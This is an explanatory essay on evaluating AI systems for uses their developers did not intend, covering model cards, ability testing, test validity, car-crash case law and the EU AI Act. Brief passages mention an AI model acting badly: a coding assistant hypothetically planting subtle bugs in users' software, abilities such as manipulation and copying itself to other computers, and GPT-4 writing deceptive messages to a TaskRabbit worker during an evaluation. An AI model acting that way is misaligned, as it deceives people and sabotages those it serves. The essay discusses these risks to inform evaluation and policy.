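# Evaluating AI systems for uses their developers did not intend

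## What intended purpose means and what lies outside it

Developers test an AI system mainly for the work they built it to do, but people also use it for other work. Evaluation for unintended uses is the branch of AI testing that covers this other work, some of it valuable and some of it dangerous. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, defines AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, to inform decisions about their use. The decision might be whether to release a system, buy it, or give it a job that nobody has tried it on.

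A hypothetical office assistant joins a company's video meetings, transcribes them and sends round a summary of who promised what. Its developer (the company that built and first supplied it) describes it as a tool for internal business meetings in English, where everyone knows about the recording and someone checks the summary before acting on it. That description is the assistant's intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions for which the developer says it built the system. EU law defines the term more exactly and attaches duties to it. Any use outside the intended purpose is an off-purpose use, whether the person behind it is helpful, careless or malicious.

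### The model and the system around it

The assistant contains two models (trained networks), one that transcribes speech and one that summarizes the transcript. The system is those models plus everything around them, including the meeting window, the access to calendars and email, and the notice that a recording has begun. A model test might run a hundred hours of speech through the first model and count the wrong words. A system test would put the finished assistant into a meeting and check whether the right person received the right task and whether anyone could switch off the recording notice.

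Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, criticise evaluators for concentrating on models rather than whole systems. In their example, a good object-recognition network does not make a self-driving car safe, because the car also has to manoeuvre and avoid obstacles. Tools and safeguards can also change what a system does. An assistant with access to email can do things that its language model can't do alone, while a filter may block something the model does readily.

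A use can also lie outside a model's intended purpose but within that of a product built on it. The model card (a short document that a developer publishes with a model) for OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, a speech-recognition model that anyone may download, recommends against use in high-risk domains. IT Brew's *Over 40 health systems are using allegedly error-prone OpenAI transcription tool* (2024), summarising an Associated Press investigation, reports that some 30,000 clinicians and 40 US health systems were transcribing notes with a Whisper-based tool from a company called Nabla. The tool was intended for clinical use, although OpenAI had advised against using the model in such settings. General accuracy scores for Whisper can't show whether Nabla's tool is fit for a clinic, so someone has to test the tool itself on clinical speech.

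### Four kinds of off-purpose use

Some off-purpose uses are good ideas. For example, a deaf employee might, with her colleagues' agreement, keep the assistant's transcript open at lunch to follow the conversation. OpenAI similarly thought Whisper could improve accessibility tools, but warned that the model could not transcribe in real time without further work. A beneficial new use needs a new test, because a transcript that is accurate enough to file may arrive too late for her to join in.

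When a system is used beyond the tested conditions, the task stays the same but the setting changes. For example, the company's Cardiff office might run the assistant on meetings in Welsh, or a plant manager might run it on a noisy factory floor. Nothing prevents such use, and the summaries look as tidy as before. OpenAI reports that Whisper performs strongly in about ten languages and less accurately in languages for which it had less training data. In these cases, the evaluator can often repeat the old measurements in the new conditions.

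Careless misuse means ignoring a limit without wishing anyone ill, as when a manager pastes an unchecked summary into an employee's disciplinary file. Whisper sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke. Fortune (2024) reported that a University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings said he had found invented sentences in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he tried to improve the model. One researcher's count is no guide to the rate elsewhere, but it is reason enough to treat "someone checks the summary" as a condition of use. Watching users will show whether they really do check, which an accuracy test can't measure.

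Deliberate misuse requires a person who wants or accepts the harm, such as an employer who feeds secret canteen recordings into the assistant to learn who is organising a union. In its Whisper model card, OpenAI said the model could be used for surveillance and might be able to recognise particular people. It then played down the surveillance concern, saying it expected that the cost of transcription was not what limited such projects, but the card gives no evidence for this. Evaluators use the term "dual-use capability" for an ability that has legitimate uses but could also serve serious harm, and they have separate methods for measuring it.

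### Unintended, unforeseen, forbidden, harmful

These words are easy to confuse. A use is unintended if it lies outside the developer's stated purpose, unforeseen if the developer did not expect it, forbidden if the law or the terms of use prohibit it, and harmful if it leaves somebody worse off. The table applies the four words to invented uses of the meeting assistant, assuming that the terms of use prohibit secret recordings and all recordings of children.

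| Illustration: a use of the meeting assistant | Unintended | Unforeseen | Forbidden | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary team meeting, the assistant mishears one speaker's accent and credits her work to someone else | no | no | no | yes |
| A deaf employee follows a lunchtime conversation | yes | no | no | no |
| A speech therapist uses the time stamps to measure a consenting patient's pauses | yes | yes | no | no |
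| A manager ranks staff by how many words they speak | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A teacher records a school debate for a sick pupil, with every parent's consent | yes | no | yes | no |
| An employer searches secret recordings for union organisers | yes | no | yes | yes |

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) examines a real counterpart to the first row, a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, partly to support human moderators. The classifier's first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A moderator who relied on it as the developer intended could have treated the people who wrote those comments unfairly.

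Whether a use of the same model is forbidden can depend on how the user accesses it. OpenAI prohibits certain high-stakes uses of Whisper through its API, which lets other companies' software use models running on OpenAI's computers. For the downloadable version, it only recommends against high-risk use, as a spokesperson explained to Fox in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*.

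A developer may foresee misuse only in part. OpenAI had prepared for people to run disinformation campaigns with GPT-3, its 2020 language model, but it then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI admitted that it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common. A developer can therefore anticipate a misuse and still spend its testing effort in the wrong place.

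### Why general-purpose models strain the idea

The meeting assistant's developer specified its intended purpose, so we can identify uses that fall outside it. This is harder for a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks and go into many different products. Xia and Zhu define general AI as handling "a wide array of tasks and uses, both intended and unintended by developers", whereas narrow AI serves a specific task or set of tasks. Under this definition, a test that covers only the intended uses leaves out part of what makes the model general. Xia and Zhu therefore prescribe an additional kind of test for general AI, capability evaluation, which covers planned, unplanned, emerging and dangerous abilities.

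They prescribe no such test for narrow AI, which seems too simple. Whisper is narrow by their definition, since OpenAI trained it mainly to transcribe and translate speech. Yet OpenAI says the model may have other abilities, such as classifying speakers, particularly after extra training, and says it has not robustly evaluated them. A narrow system has fewer unplanned uses than a general one, but it can still have some.

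Developers sell general-purpose models on their breadth. On the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI promises help with tedious tasks such as filling in online forms and updating customer records. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots" to the model's system card, a longer document on abilities, limits and safeguards. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra, and OpenAI describes them as "built to handle everything". Taken literally, that description leaves no use outside the agents' intended purpose.

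Developers also cannot list every use of their systems. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that, despite extensive testing, it could not predict all the beneficial uses of its technology or all the abuses. This admission supported OpenAI's argument for gradual release, but it is hard to dispute, because users can ask a language model for anything they can put into words.

The idea of an intended purpose is somewhat more useful when applied to a specific product. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists six channels through which Google distributes Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model from November 2025, including a chat app, a search feature and a programming interface for other companies. Nobody can say much about the purpose of the model as a whole, but a company that builds a homework tutor on it can say quite exactly what the tutor is for. An evaluator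 can then ask what else pupils will use it for.

### How developers came to state intended uses

Partnership on AI's *Research Themes on Documentation for Transparency* traces documentation for models and systems back to templates that researchers drew up for datasets. In these, the makers of a dataset explained why they had created it, what it was for and what its limits were. Mitchell and colleagues presented the version for models, the model card, at a conference in January 2019. They wanted it to be one or two pages long, with a section on intended use under three headings: primary intended uses, primary intended users, and out-of-scope uses. The last heading was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. Under it, developers were to name the technologies that people might confuse with the model and the related settings in which they might try to use it.

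Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a smile detector allows cartoon effects and aids for blind people but rules out detecting emotions, because the annotators had labelled how faces looked and not what people felt. Because the card gives this reason, a reader can work out that the detector is equally unfit to measure customer satisfaction, which the card never mentions. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

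Most developers have been less thorough. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) read 265 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. About 27% named out-of-scope uses, 21% named malicious uses or misuse, and 14% gave terms of use. These shares are probably lower across all model documents, since the study kept only those that touched on ethics. One card it quotes, for the language model Falcon-180B, excludes production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation", so the exclusion no longer applies once somebody carries out the assessment.

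The headings don't mean the same thing everywhere, either. Gao and colleagues count a use as misuse only if the user knows the risks and goes ahead, so the careless manager with the disciplinary file would not qualify. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps the 2019 headings but lists misuse under out-of-scope uses. *Building Trust* (2024) objects that intended-use statements cover who should use a model and for what, but not how. It proposes a separate entry called "scope" for known problems that the developer will not fix. "Scope" in this sense refers to the problems the developer takes responsibility for, rather than the uses the model is meant for. A developer could then release a language model without protections and declare attacks through planted instructions out of scope.

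System cards also cover safeguards. In slides posted by the US Department of Energy (2023), OpenAI listed "domains of appropriate or inappropriate use" among the contents of system cards, along with capabilities and limitations. However, recent documents from OpenAI and Google often describe a model's purpose in little detail and its tests for dangerous abilities at length. In its card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind names applications that need capabilities such as advanced coding or long context, without saying who should use them or where. The card also reports tests for severe risks in five domains, including weapons, hacking and manipulation. In its 2026 card for *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the company calls the model well suited to "users, developers, and enterprises", which covers almost everyone. The company can be more specific about a specialized product. In its card for a robotics model,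 Google DeepMind (2026) names spatial understanding and judging whether a robot has completed its task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra opens with the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws, and with the protections against it.

### Who tests beyond the intended purpose

Developers want to know whether they can safely release a system, and with which safeguards. The maker of the meeting assistant would test whether it could be used to record a meeting secretly and, if so, change the product before selling it. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes this kind of work on a larger scale, with a pre-deployment risk assessment that runs from training through product development to policy. Developers know their systems best and can fix the problems they find, but they also have a commercial interest in selling the product.

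Outside evaluators, including academic researchers, auditors and regulators, want to know whether the developer's claims hold and what the developer overlooked. Burden and colleagues describe researchers as mostly seeking to understand how systems behave. Regulators look for guarantees about safety, risks to society and compliance with the law. Mitchell and colleagues had already recommended third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside model cards, because a card alone can be misleading.

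Owners, the people and organisations that hold or run a system whether or not they built it, usually have a particular job in mind for it. A company that already pays for the meeting assistant may wonder whether it could also take notes in customer interviews. Burden and colleagues point out that such adopters ask whether a system can automate a particular task, while developers and regulators ask whether it is safe to deploy, and that both sides call the exercise "capability evaluation". A developer's capability evaluation may therefore be careful but still not tell an owner whether the system can do the job. OpenAI strongly recommends that Whisper users run their own tests in their own setting before deploying it. Gao and colleagues found that advice of this sort made up about 30% of the suggestions for reducing risk that model developers gave to those who build on their work, and that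 all but a few cases lacked substantive guidance on how to follow it.

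## Should evaluation cover uses the developer did not intend?

The demand that developers evaluate an AI system "for any use" can mean three things. Under full coverage, the developer tests every use that people might find. Under no automatic exclusion, the developer may skip a use because it is unlikely, harmless or too expensive to study, but never just because nobody intended it. Under ability testing, the developer measures abilities that many uses share, such as writing working code or telling one voice from another, without trying to list the uses.

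### Why nobody can test every use

Even a simple product has too many possible uses to test them all. Suppose the developer of the meeting assistant distinguishes ten kinds of meeting, twenty languages, five levels of background noise and six things people do with a summary. Testing each of the 6,000 combinations on fifty one-hour recordings would require 300,000 hours of meetings, and adding ten accents would raise that to three million. These figures cover only the uses the developer has already thought of. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing AI under real conditions, warns that the variety in how people interact with AI presents "almost infinite complexities" for anyone who wants a comprehensive scheme.

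A benchmark is a shared set of test tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. It is finite and somebody chose its contents, so it can't represent everything outside it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) mocks claims to the contrary with a story from a 1974 Sesame Street book. In the story, Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

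Some uses don't exist yet when the developer runs its tests. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) point out that users may find new applications after release, and that a model may later work with tools nobody has built yet. They are among the strongest advocates of wide testing, but they ask only that tests cover as many plausible routes to extreme harm as possible.

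The disagreement is about the other two readings. Someone can hold either one without the other, though people often conflate them. A hospital might insist that the supplier of its transcription tool study unintended uses one at a time, in a working clinic, and have no interest in general scores for the underlying model. A developer might run many ability tests and never ask what customers do with the product.

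### The case for a wide scope

Shevlane and colleagues' paper is an early statement of the case for evaluating unintended uses. Its 21 authors come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. The case rests on four premises, which support different conclusions.

One premise is that harm does not depend on the developer's intentions. If an employer uses an AI assistant to identify a union organiser from secret recordings, the organiser loses her job whether or not the developer intended that use. Shevlane and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that ignores intended purpose. Under it, a model counts as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's wishes. Intention does matter for blame, and few people would blame a knife maker for a stabbing, but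 an evaluator is trying to find out what could happen rather than who is at fault. I see no good objection to this premise, but it shows only that unintended uses should not be automatically excluded from evaluation. It gives no reason to prefer ability tests to studies of particular uses.

A second premise is that general-purpose models have no single purpose, so telling developers to test a model for its purpose gives them little guidance. Shevlane and colleagues note that many proposed rules address the risks of particular applications, such as those the draft EU AI Act classed as high-risk, but argue that a model with dangerous enough abilities could do harm even in an application that seems low-risk. For example, a coding assistant with the relevant skills could slip subtle bugs into its users' software for someone to exploit later. This premise supports ability testing for general-purpose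 models, but is a weaker argument for testing a specific product such as the homework tutor in this way.

Models can also have abilities their developers did not plan. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, could greatly improve its performance. OpenAI could not have learned this from a statement of GPT-3's purpose. The example supports looking for abilities beyond the planned ones, but it also shows a limit of ability testing, because a test run before the discovery would have underrated the model. Shevlane and colleagues list such hidden abilities among the limitations of their approach.

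The last premise is that developers have access that others lack, since outsiders usually have to send a model requests over the internet. But developers may prefer not to find a danger, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) publicised in March 2024. A developer that discovers its model can help hackers, and can't prevent it, must then admit to releasing it knowingly. Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead this kind of testing. Shevlane and colleagues also want outside researchers and auditors to have access, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Developers' special access gives them a duty to take part in testing, but it doesn't justify letting them judge their own results.

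The paper's scope is also narrower than "any use" because it concerns extreme harm, meaning something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine dangerous abilities a model might have, including cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring weapons and copying itself to other computers. It deliberately leaves out the risk that a model does an important job badly, so it doesn't cover a manager who puts an unchecked summary in a disciplinary file, or an office in Cardiff that runs the assistant in Welsh. The case for studying those uses has to rest on the first premise.

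Google DeepMind and OpenAI now do much of what the paper recommended, as the tests for dangerous abilities in their model and system cards show. The companies have their own reasons for this, and their practice is not itself an argument for testing unintended uses. Schwartz and colleagues, whose main interest is in realistic settings, also support a wide scope. They recommend consulting the people a system will affect, partly because they can reveal uses and benefits that the developer did not anticipate. Evaluation would then also cover good uses, which tests for a list of dangerous abilities will not reveal.

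### A test result is valid for a use

In testing, validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, treats validity as a property of the interpretation or use of a score, not of the test itself, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies his account to machine learning. An evaluator must first state the conclusion she wants to draw from the score, then state the conditions under which it would follow, and then argue that those conditions hold.

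In symbols, she runs a model *f* on evaluation data *Dₑ*, applies a metric *ℓ* to get a score *s*, and follows a decision rule *d(s)*. Suppose the meeting assistant gets 4% of words wrong in recordings of English business meetings, and the rule is to release it if the error rate is below 5%. The decision is sound if the recordings resemble customers' meetings and someone checks each summary. Now suppose a company wants to use the transcripts as evidence in disciplinary hearings. The model, data, metric and score are unchanged, but the conclusion now also requires that errors rarely change who said what or reverse the meaning. The metric counts a missing "not" as only one wrong word, and nobody has checked how often that happens.

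Defenders of purpose-bound evaluation are right that a developer should test for the stated purpose and claim nothing beyond what it tested. But their validity objection does not justify automatically excluding other uses, because every use needs its own evidence, whether the system is transcribing a meeting or a hearing. A developer that knows customers are using transcripts in hearings can write down that use, collect suitable recordings and test it.

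It does more damage to ability testing. Raji and colleagues trace how benchmarks lost their connection with particular jobs. In the 1960s, buyers ran benchmark programs on several computers to decide which to buy. In the 1980s, researchers backed by IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA began to compete on shared tasks in speech recognition and machine translation, where scores were supposed to reflect practical work. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of English-language exercises, came later, and people began to read their scores as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that the creators of such benchmarks chose tasks largely for convenience, without a theory of the ability being tested. They add that benchmarks remain useful if people don't claim that they measure progress towards such general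 abilities.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that more than half had either a contested definition of what they were measuring or no definition. Slightly fewer than half came with no reported evidence or justification that they measured what they were meant to. The paper concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless. That goes a little too far, because a test can work even if nobody has shown that it does, but nobody should rely on such a test when deciding whether to release a system.

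The best reply is to test narrower abilities. "Can the model break into this type of server, with these tools, in eight hours?" is a good test question, whereas "Does the model understand language?" is too broad. If the model breaks in, that result is informative about every use that requires breaking into such servers. Failure is much weaker evidence, because someone with a better prompt may get a different result, as happened with GPT-3. The reply therefore works for specific abilities that a test has demonstrated, only partly for findings that an ability is missing, and not for broad scores.

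### Safety depends on the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, you can't say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it. The exceptions are outputs objectionable in any setting, such as sexual images of children. The best example they give of why context matters is phishing, which uses emails to trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the linked page or attachment, which the model never receives. A developer could make a model refuse all phishing only by making it refuse to write emails.

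Narayanan and Kapoor say the same of biological weapons, since most questions a would-be attacker asks concern ordinary biology. They therefore think it is pointless to test whether someone can misuse a model, because someone always can. They argue that evaluators should instead ask what the model adds to the means attackers already have, and where to put the defences. The defences against phishing are mostly email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

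This is a strong objection to any developer that runs a set of ability tests and then declares its model safe. It's a much weaker objection to ability testing itself, because Narayanan and Kapoor want such tests too. For example, they want evaluators to find out whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack, from gathering personal information to hiding its traces, so that defenders have early warning. They object to treating the result as proof that the model is safe. Their argument also counts against automatically excluding unintended uses from evaluation, since hardly any developer intends its model to be used for phishing, and they plainly think phishing is worth studying.

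A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting, and that choosing between them takes skill. That seems right, but it concerns where to put safeguards. An evaluator may well find a danger by testing the model and then recommend a fix outside it.

Most existing safety tests do not cover the setting in which a system is used. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that most examined only a model's outputs. Few examined how people interact with a system or how it affects society. Evaluations that fill this gap need not be limited to intended uses. The paper distinguishes tests of intended uses under idealised conditions from studies of how people actually try to use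 a system, and the latter will reveal many uses that nobody intended.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's government institute for AI safety (Singapore AISI), recommends that evaluators match their tests to a system's domain, use and audience. For a tool that writes medical notes, it recommends using summaries of consultations instead of multiple-choice questions. It also recommends reproducing the real tools, filters and stored history.

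Much of Singapore AISI's guidance ties evaluation to a system's purpose, but evaluators following it also test edge cases and malicious inputs. They begin by asking what the system can do and how it might fail. For a customer-service chatbot, they would test whether a customer can persuade it to hand over someone else's data. The system's purpose determines where the test takes place and who the simulated users are, but it doesn't limit what those users may try.

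### Assurance without operating conditions

Safety engineers normally certify a product for stated conditions. An inspector can certify a lift up to a maximum load, for example, but could not certify it for any load at all. Assuring an AI system likewise means showing that the risk stays acceptable within limits that someone has to specify. A developer can't offer assurance for "whatever people do with it", because no result would count as a pass.

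A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod that meets the safety standard for a car part. If the standard did not exist, the rod would be just as strong and safe, but we would know less about its safety, so it would be foolish to use it.

The example supports both sides of the argument about unintended uses. Nobody can vouch for a system without defined operating conditions, so the objection holds against anyone who offers wide testing as assurance. But the danger exists whether or not anyone has defined those conditions, so it makes sense to look for it. Rauh and colleagues describe how exploratory evaluation, such as open-ended probing, can reveal a new kind of harm, which a directed evaluation can then measure with a defined test. If the developer learns that the Cardiff office holds its meetings in Welsh, it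 can define operating conditions for that use, including the language, the number of speakers and the acceptable error rate, and either support the use or advise against it.

### Cost and false reassurance

Testing an additional use takes time from testing something else, often the work most customers bought the system to do. Specialised uses also require paid specialists, such as a speech therapist to judge whether the assistant's time stamps are precise enough for therapy.

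Ability tests can reduce the time an evaluation takes, though less often than their advocates might hope. Suppose that a proper study of one use takes 40 hours, and that four unintended uses all require the assistant to tell voices apart. Studying all four would take 160 hours. A 30-hour test of that ability would make all four studies unnecessary if the assistant clearly lacks it, but would save no time if the assistant has it. Counting only hours, the test is worth running first if the chance of clearly ruling out the ability is more than 30/160, or about 19%. Ruling out an ability is hard for deliberate misuse, because a determined person will try harder than the evaluator did.

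Some tests carry their own risks. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a dataset for measuring a dangerous ability could help someone train a model to have it, and that the prompts evaluators devise could help attackers. During one evaluation of GPT-4, testers used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs.

These are good reasons to leave some uses out, but automatically excluding unintended uses doesn't take them into account. A developer can rank uses by expected harm and stop when the money runs out. Cost can't justify putting every intended use ahead of every unintended one. A rare formatting error in an ordinary summary may matter much less than a common error in a disciplinary file.

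The risk of false reassurance is a harder objection to answer. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls badly designed benchmarks traps, because the stated goal can sound like what a user needs while the test measures something else. A broader stated goal can mislead more users. It can also mislead regulators. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that several provisions of the EU AI Act rely on benchmarks, and argues that benchmarks need the same scrutiny as the models they test. A developer may also train a model to pass a well-known safety test, and passing is then very weak evidence that the model is safe.

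*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews 52 studies of evaluation practice, suggests that a better metric or better statistics may bring little improvement if the scope of a test, or the way people interpret it, doesn't match the intended use. Promising better tests may therefore not be enough to answer critics of wide testing. A more convincing reply is that narrow testing misleads people too. A company that reads "passed all tests" on a meeting assistant won't necessarily notice that every test was in English. Still, the critics are largely right that a report claiming to cover general safety invites more misplaced trust than one about English meetings, so evaluators who test widely have to state more carefully what they tried and what they left out.

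### Two car crashes

American courts had a similar argument about cars in the 1960s. The first relevant ruling was *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), from the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Roy Evans was crossing an intersection in a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon when another car hit it from the left. The side collapsed and killed him. His widow argued that General Motors should have fitted side rails, as a competitor did, and was negligent in not testing the design.

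The court dismissed her claim two to one. It accepted that General Motors could foresee collisions, but held that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose and that the company had to test the frame only for that purpose. The majority remarked that cars sometimes end up in water too, and that nobody was suggesting General Motors should equip them with pontoons. Judge Kiley dissented because he thought the company owed buyers reasonable protection in accidents that it could foresee and that a careful driver could not avoid.

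In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism back into his head. General Motors again argued that the intended use of a car did not include crashing it. The court called this reading "much too narrow and unrealistic". People drive cars on crowded roads, and the court cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. It held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash, and must inspect and test for designs that create an unreasonable risk of foreseeable injury. It did not decide whether the Corvair's steering was such a design, and sent the case back to the lower court.

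In *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), the Seventh Circuit observed that most other courts by then followed *Larsen*, and it overruled its own earlier decision in *Evans*.

The lesson for AI is that people who use a product for its intended purpose still face the hazards of the place where they use it. A developer that relies on someone checking the summary, knowing that customers rarely do, is in much the same position as General Motors in *Evans*. *Larsen* is therefore good support for not automatically excluding unintended uses from evaluation, at least when they are foreseeable. It does not support covering every use, because the Eighth Circuit agreed that a car need not be accident-proof or able to float, and it kept the usual protection for makers when a use is both unintended and unforeseeable.

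The analogy is weaker for deliberate misuse. Larsen crashed by accident during ordinary driving. An employer who searches recordings for union organisers has chosen a new use and is more like a driver who runs someone down on purpose. *Larsen* does not settle what a manufacturer owes that driver's victim.

Unintended uses are also easier to foresee with cars. The court could cite 49,000 deaths on American roads in 1965 alone, while an AI developer preparing a new product may have no record of what people do with it. An AI model can also show new abilities when a user phrases a request differently, which doesn't happen with a car. *Larsen* treats an unforeseeable use as a reason to excuse the maker, but abilities that nobody foresaw are among the main reasons to test AI models. Ability testing therefore requires more of developers than *Larsen* required of General Motors, and has to be defended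 on other grounds.

Some researchers would drop the comparison with product safety. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) argues that many proposed AI rules fail to address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. His criticism is reasonable for the most dangerous abilities, since product liability typically begins after someone is injured, when a court decides who should pay. Statutes written for AI developers now also impose some duties before anyone is hurt.

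## Which uses the rules require developers to assess

The most detailed of these statutes is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It requires developers to describe what a system is for, not to assess every use, and imposes heavier duties for some stated purposes than for others. For the most powerful models, the EU's rules largely disregard purpose and start from a list of dangers. The main American texts on such models are either voluntary or cover only catastrophes.

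### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its developer means it for, including the context and conditions, as described in the developer's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The engineers' private intentions don't count. An evaluator can therefore establish the purpose from these materials, and should read the advertisements as closely as the manual.

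Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition requires neither harm nor bad intentions. In this legal sense, a deaf employee who uses a meeting assistant to follow a lunchtime conversation is misusing it, and so is an employer who searches recordings for union organisers. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) refers to "readily predictable" behaviour, which fits a manager who doesn't check a summary much better than it fits an elaborate attack by a specialist.

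The duty to assess misuse comes from Article 9, not from either definition, and applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a toy or a lift, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education and border control. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruiters as an example.

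Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The developer must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and estimate how serious the risks are under intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also add any risks that come to light after the sale, and take measures against them. It has to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate information.

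Article 9 requires developers to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but its rules on testing are narrower. Tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, against metrics and thresholds that the developer chose in advance to suit that purpose. The article doesn't expressly require a test of each foreseeable misuse, though developers will often need to run such tests to evaluate the risks. For example, if the developer of a tool for sorting English CVs can foresee that recruiters will also use it on Polish ones, it would have to test the tool on some Polish CVs to do more than guess at the risk.

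### A company that screens CVs with a general assistant

Suppose a freight company receives 400 applications for five warehouse jobs. Its personnel office pays for a general AI assistant whose terms of service forbid using it for recruitment. A recruiter uploads the CVs anyway, asks the assistant to rank them and reads only the top thirty.

If the assistant's developer leaves recruitment out of everything it publishes, recruitment is outside the intended purpose. If nothing else in the developer's materials points to a high-risk use, the assistant isn't high-risk and Article 9 does not apply to its developer, even if it was easy to foresee that somebody would try using it for recruitment.

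Responsibility passes to the freight company instead. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties. The same happens to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal commentary, reads Article 25(1)(c) as covering the use of an off-the-shelf tool for a high-risk purpose, so the company could take on these duties without writing any code.

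The duties are heavy for a personnel office. According to Data Protection Report, whoever holds them must assess and reduce the risks of the specific product, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the Act, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. The documentation is harder to compile after development, and here a different company did the development. The freight company must also consider foreseeable misuse by its own staff, such as a recruiter using the prompt written for warehouse jobs to rank accountants.

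Whether Article 25 applies is debatable. It depends on someone modifying the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the purpose the developer wrote down. A recruiter who pastes in CVs changes what the system does but not that written description. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how much an owner must do before it takes on the duties. Until then, it is safer for a company to plan around the broad reading.

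Having a person make the final decision would not affect whether the freight company's system is high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that human involvement doesn't change what a system is intended for. The company probably couldn't avoid the high-risk category by calling the ranking preparatory, either. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the exemption never covers profiling. Ranking people by what their CVs suggest about them will usually be profiling.

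The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, sets out what help an AI system's original developer owes to anyone who takes on legal duties by turning the system into a high-risk one. The developer must generally cooperate, hand over enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. According to Legal 500, a developer that fails to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The duty to help does not apply if the developer clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

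The assistant's developer can rely on that exception if its ban on recruitment is clear enough. The freight company then has all the duties but no right under this provision to learn why its supplier ruled out CV screening, which may be the most useful thing for it to know. The amended article also requires written agreements between the developers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, but a supplier that has forbidden the use is unlikely to want to sign one. In most such cases, the sensible course is to stop and buy a tool built for recruitment.

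### When a broad description counts as a purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer consistently excluded recruitment. But many developers forbid sensitive uses in their terms while advertising their products as good for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) address this inconsistency in paragraphs 10 to 12.

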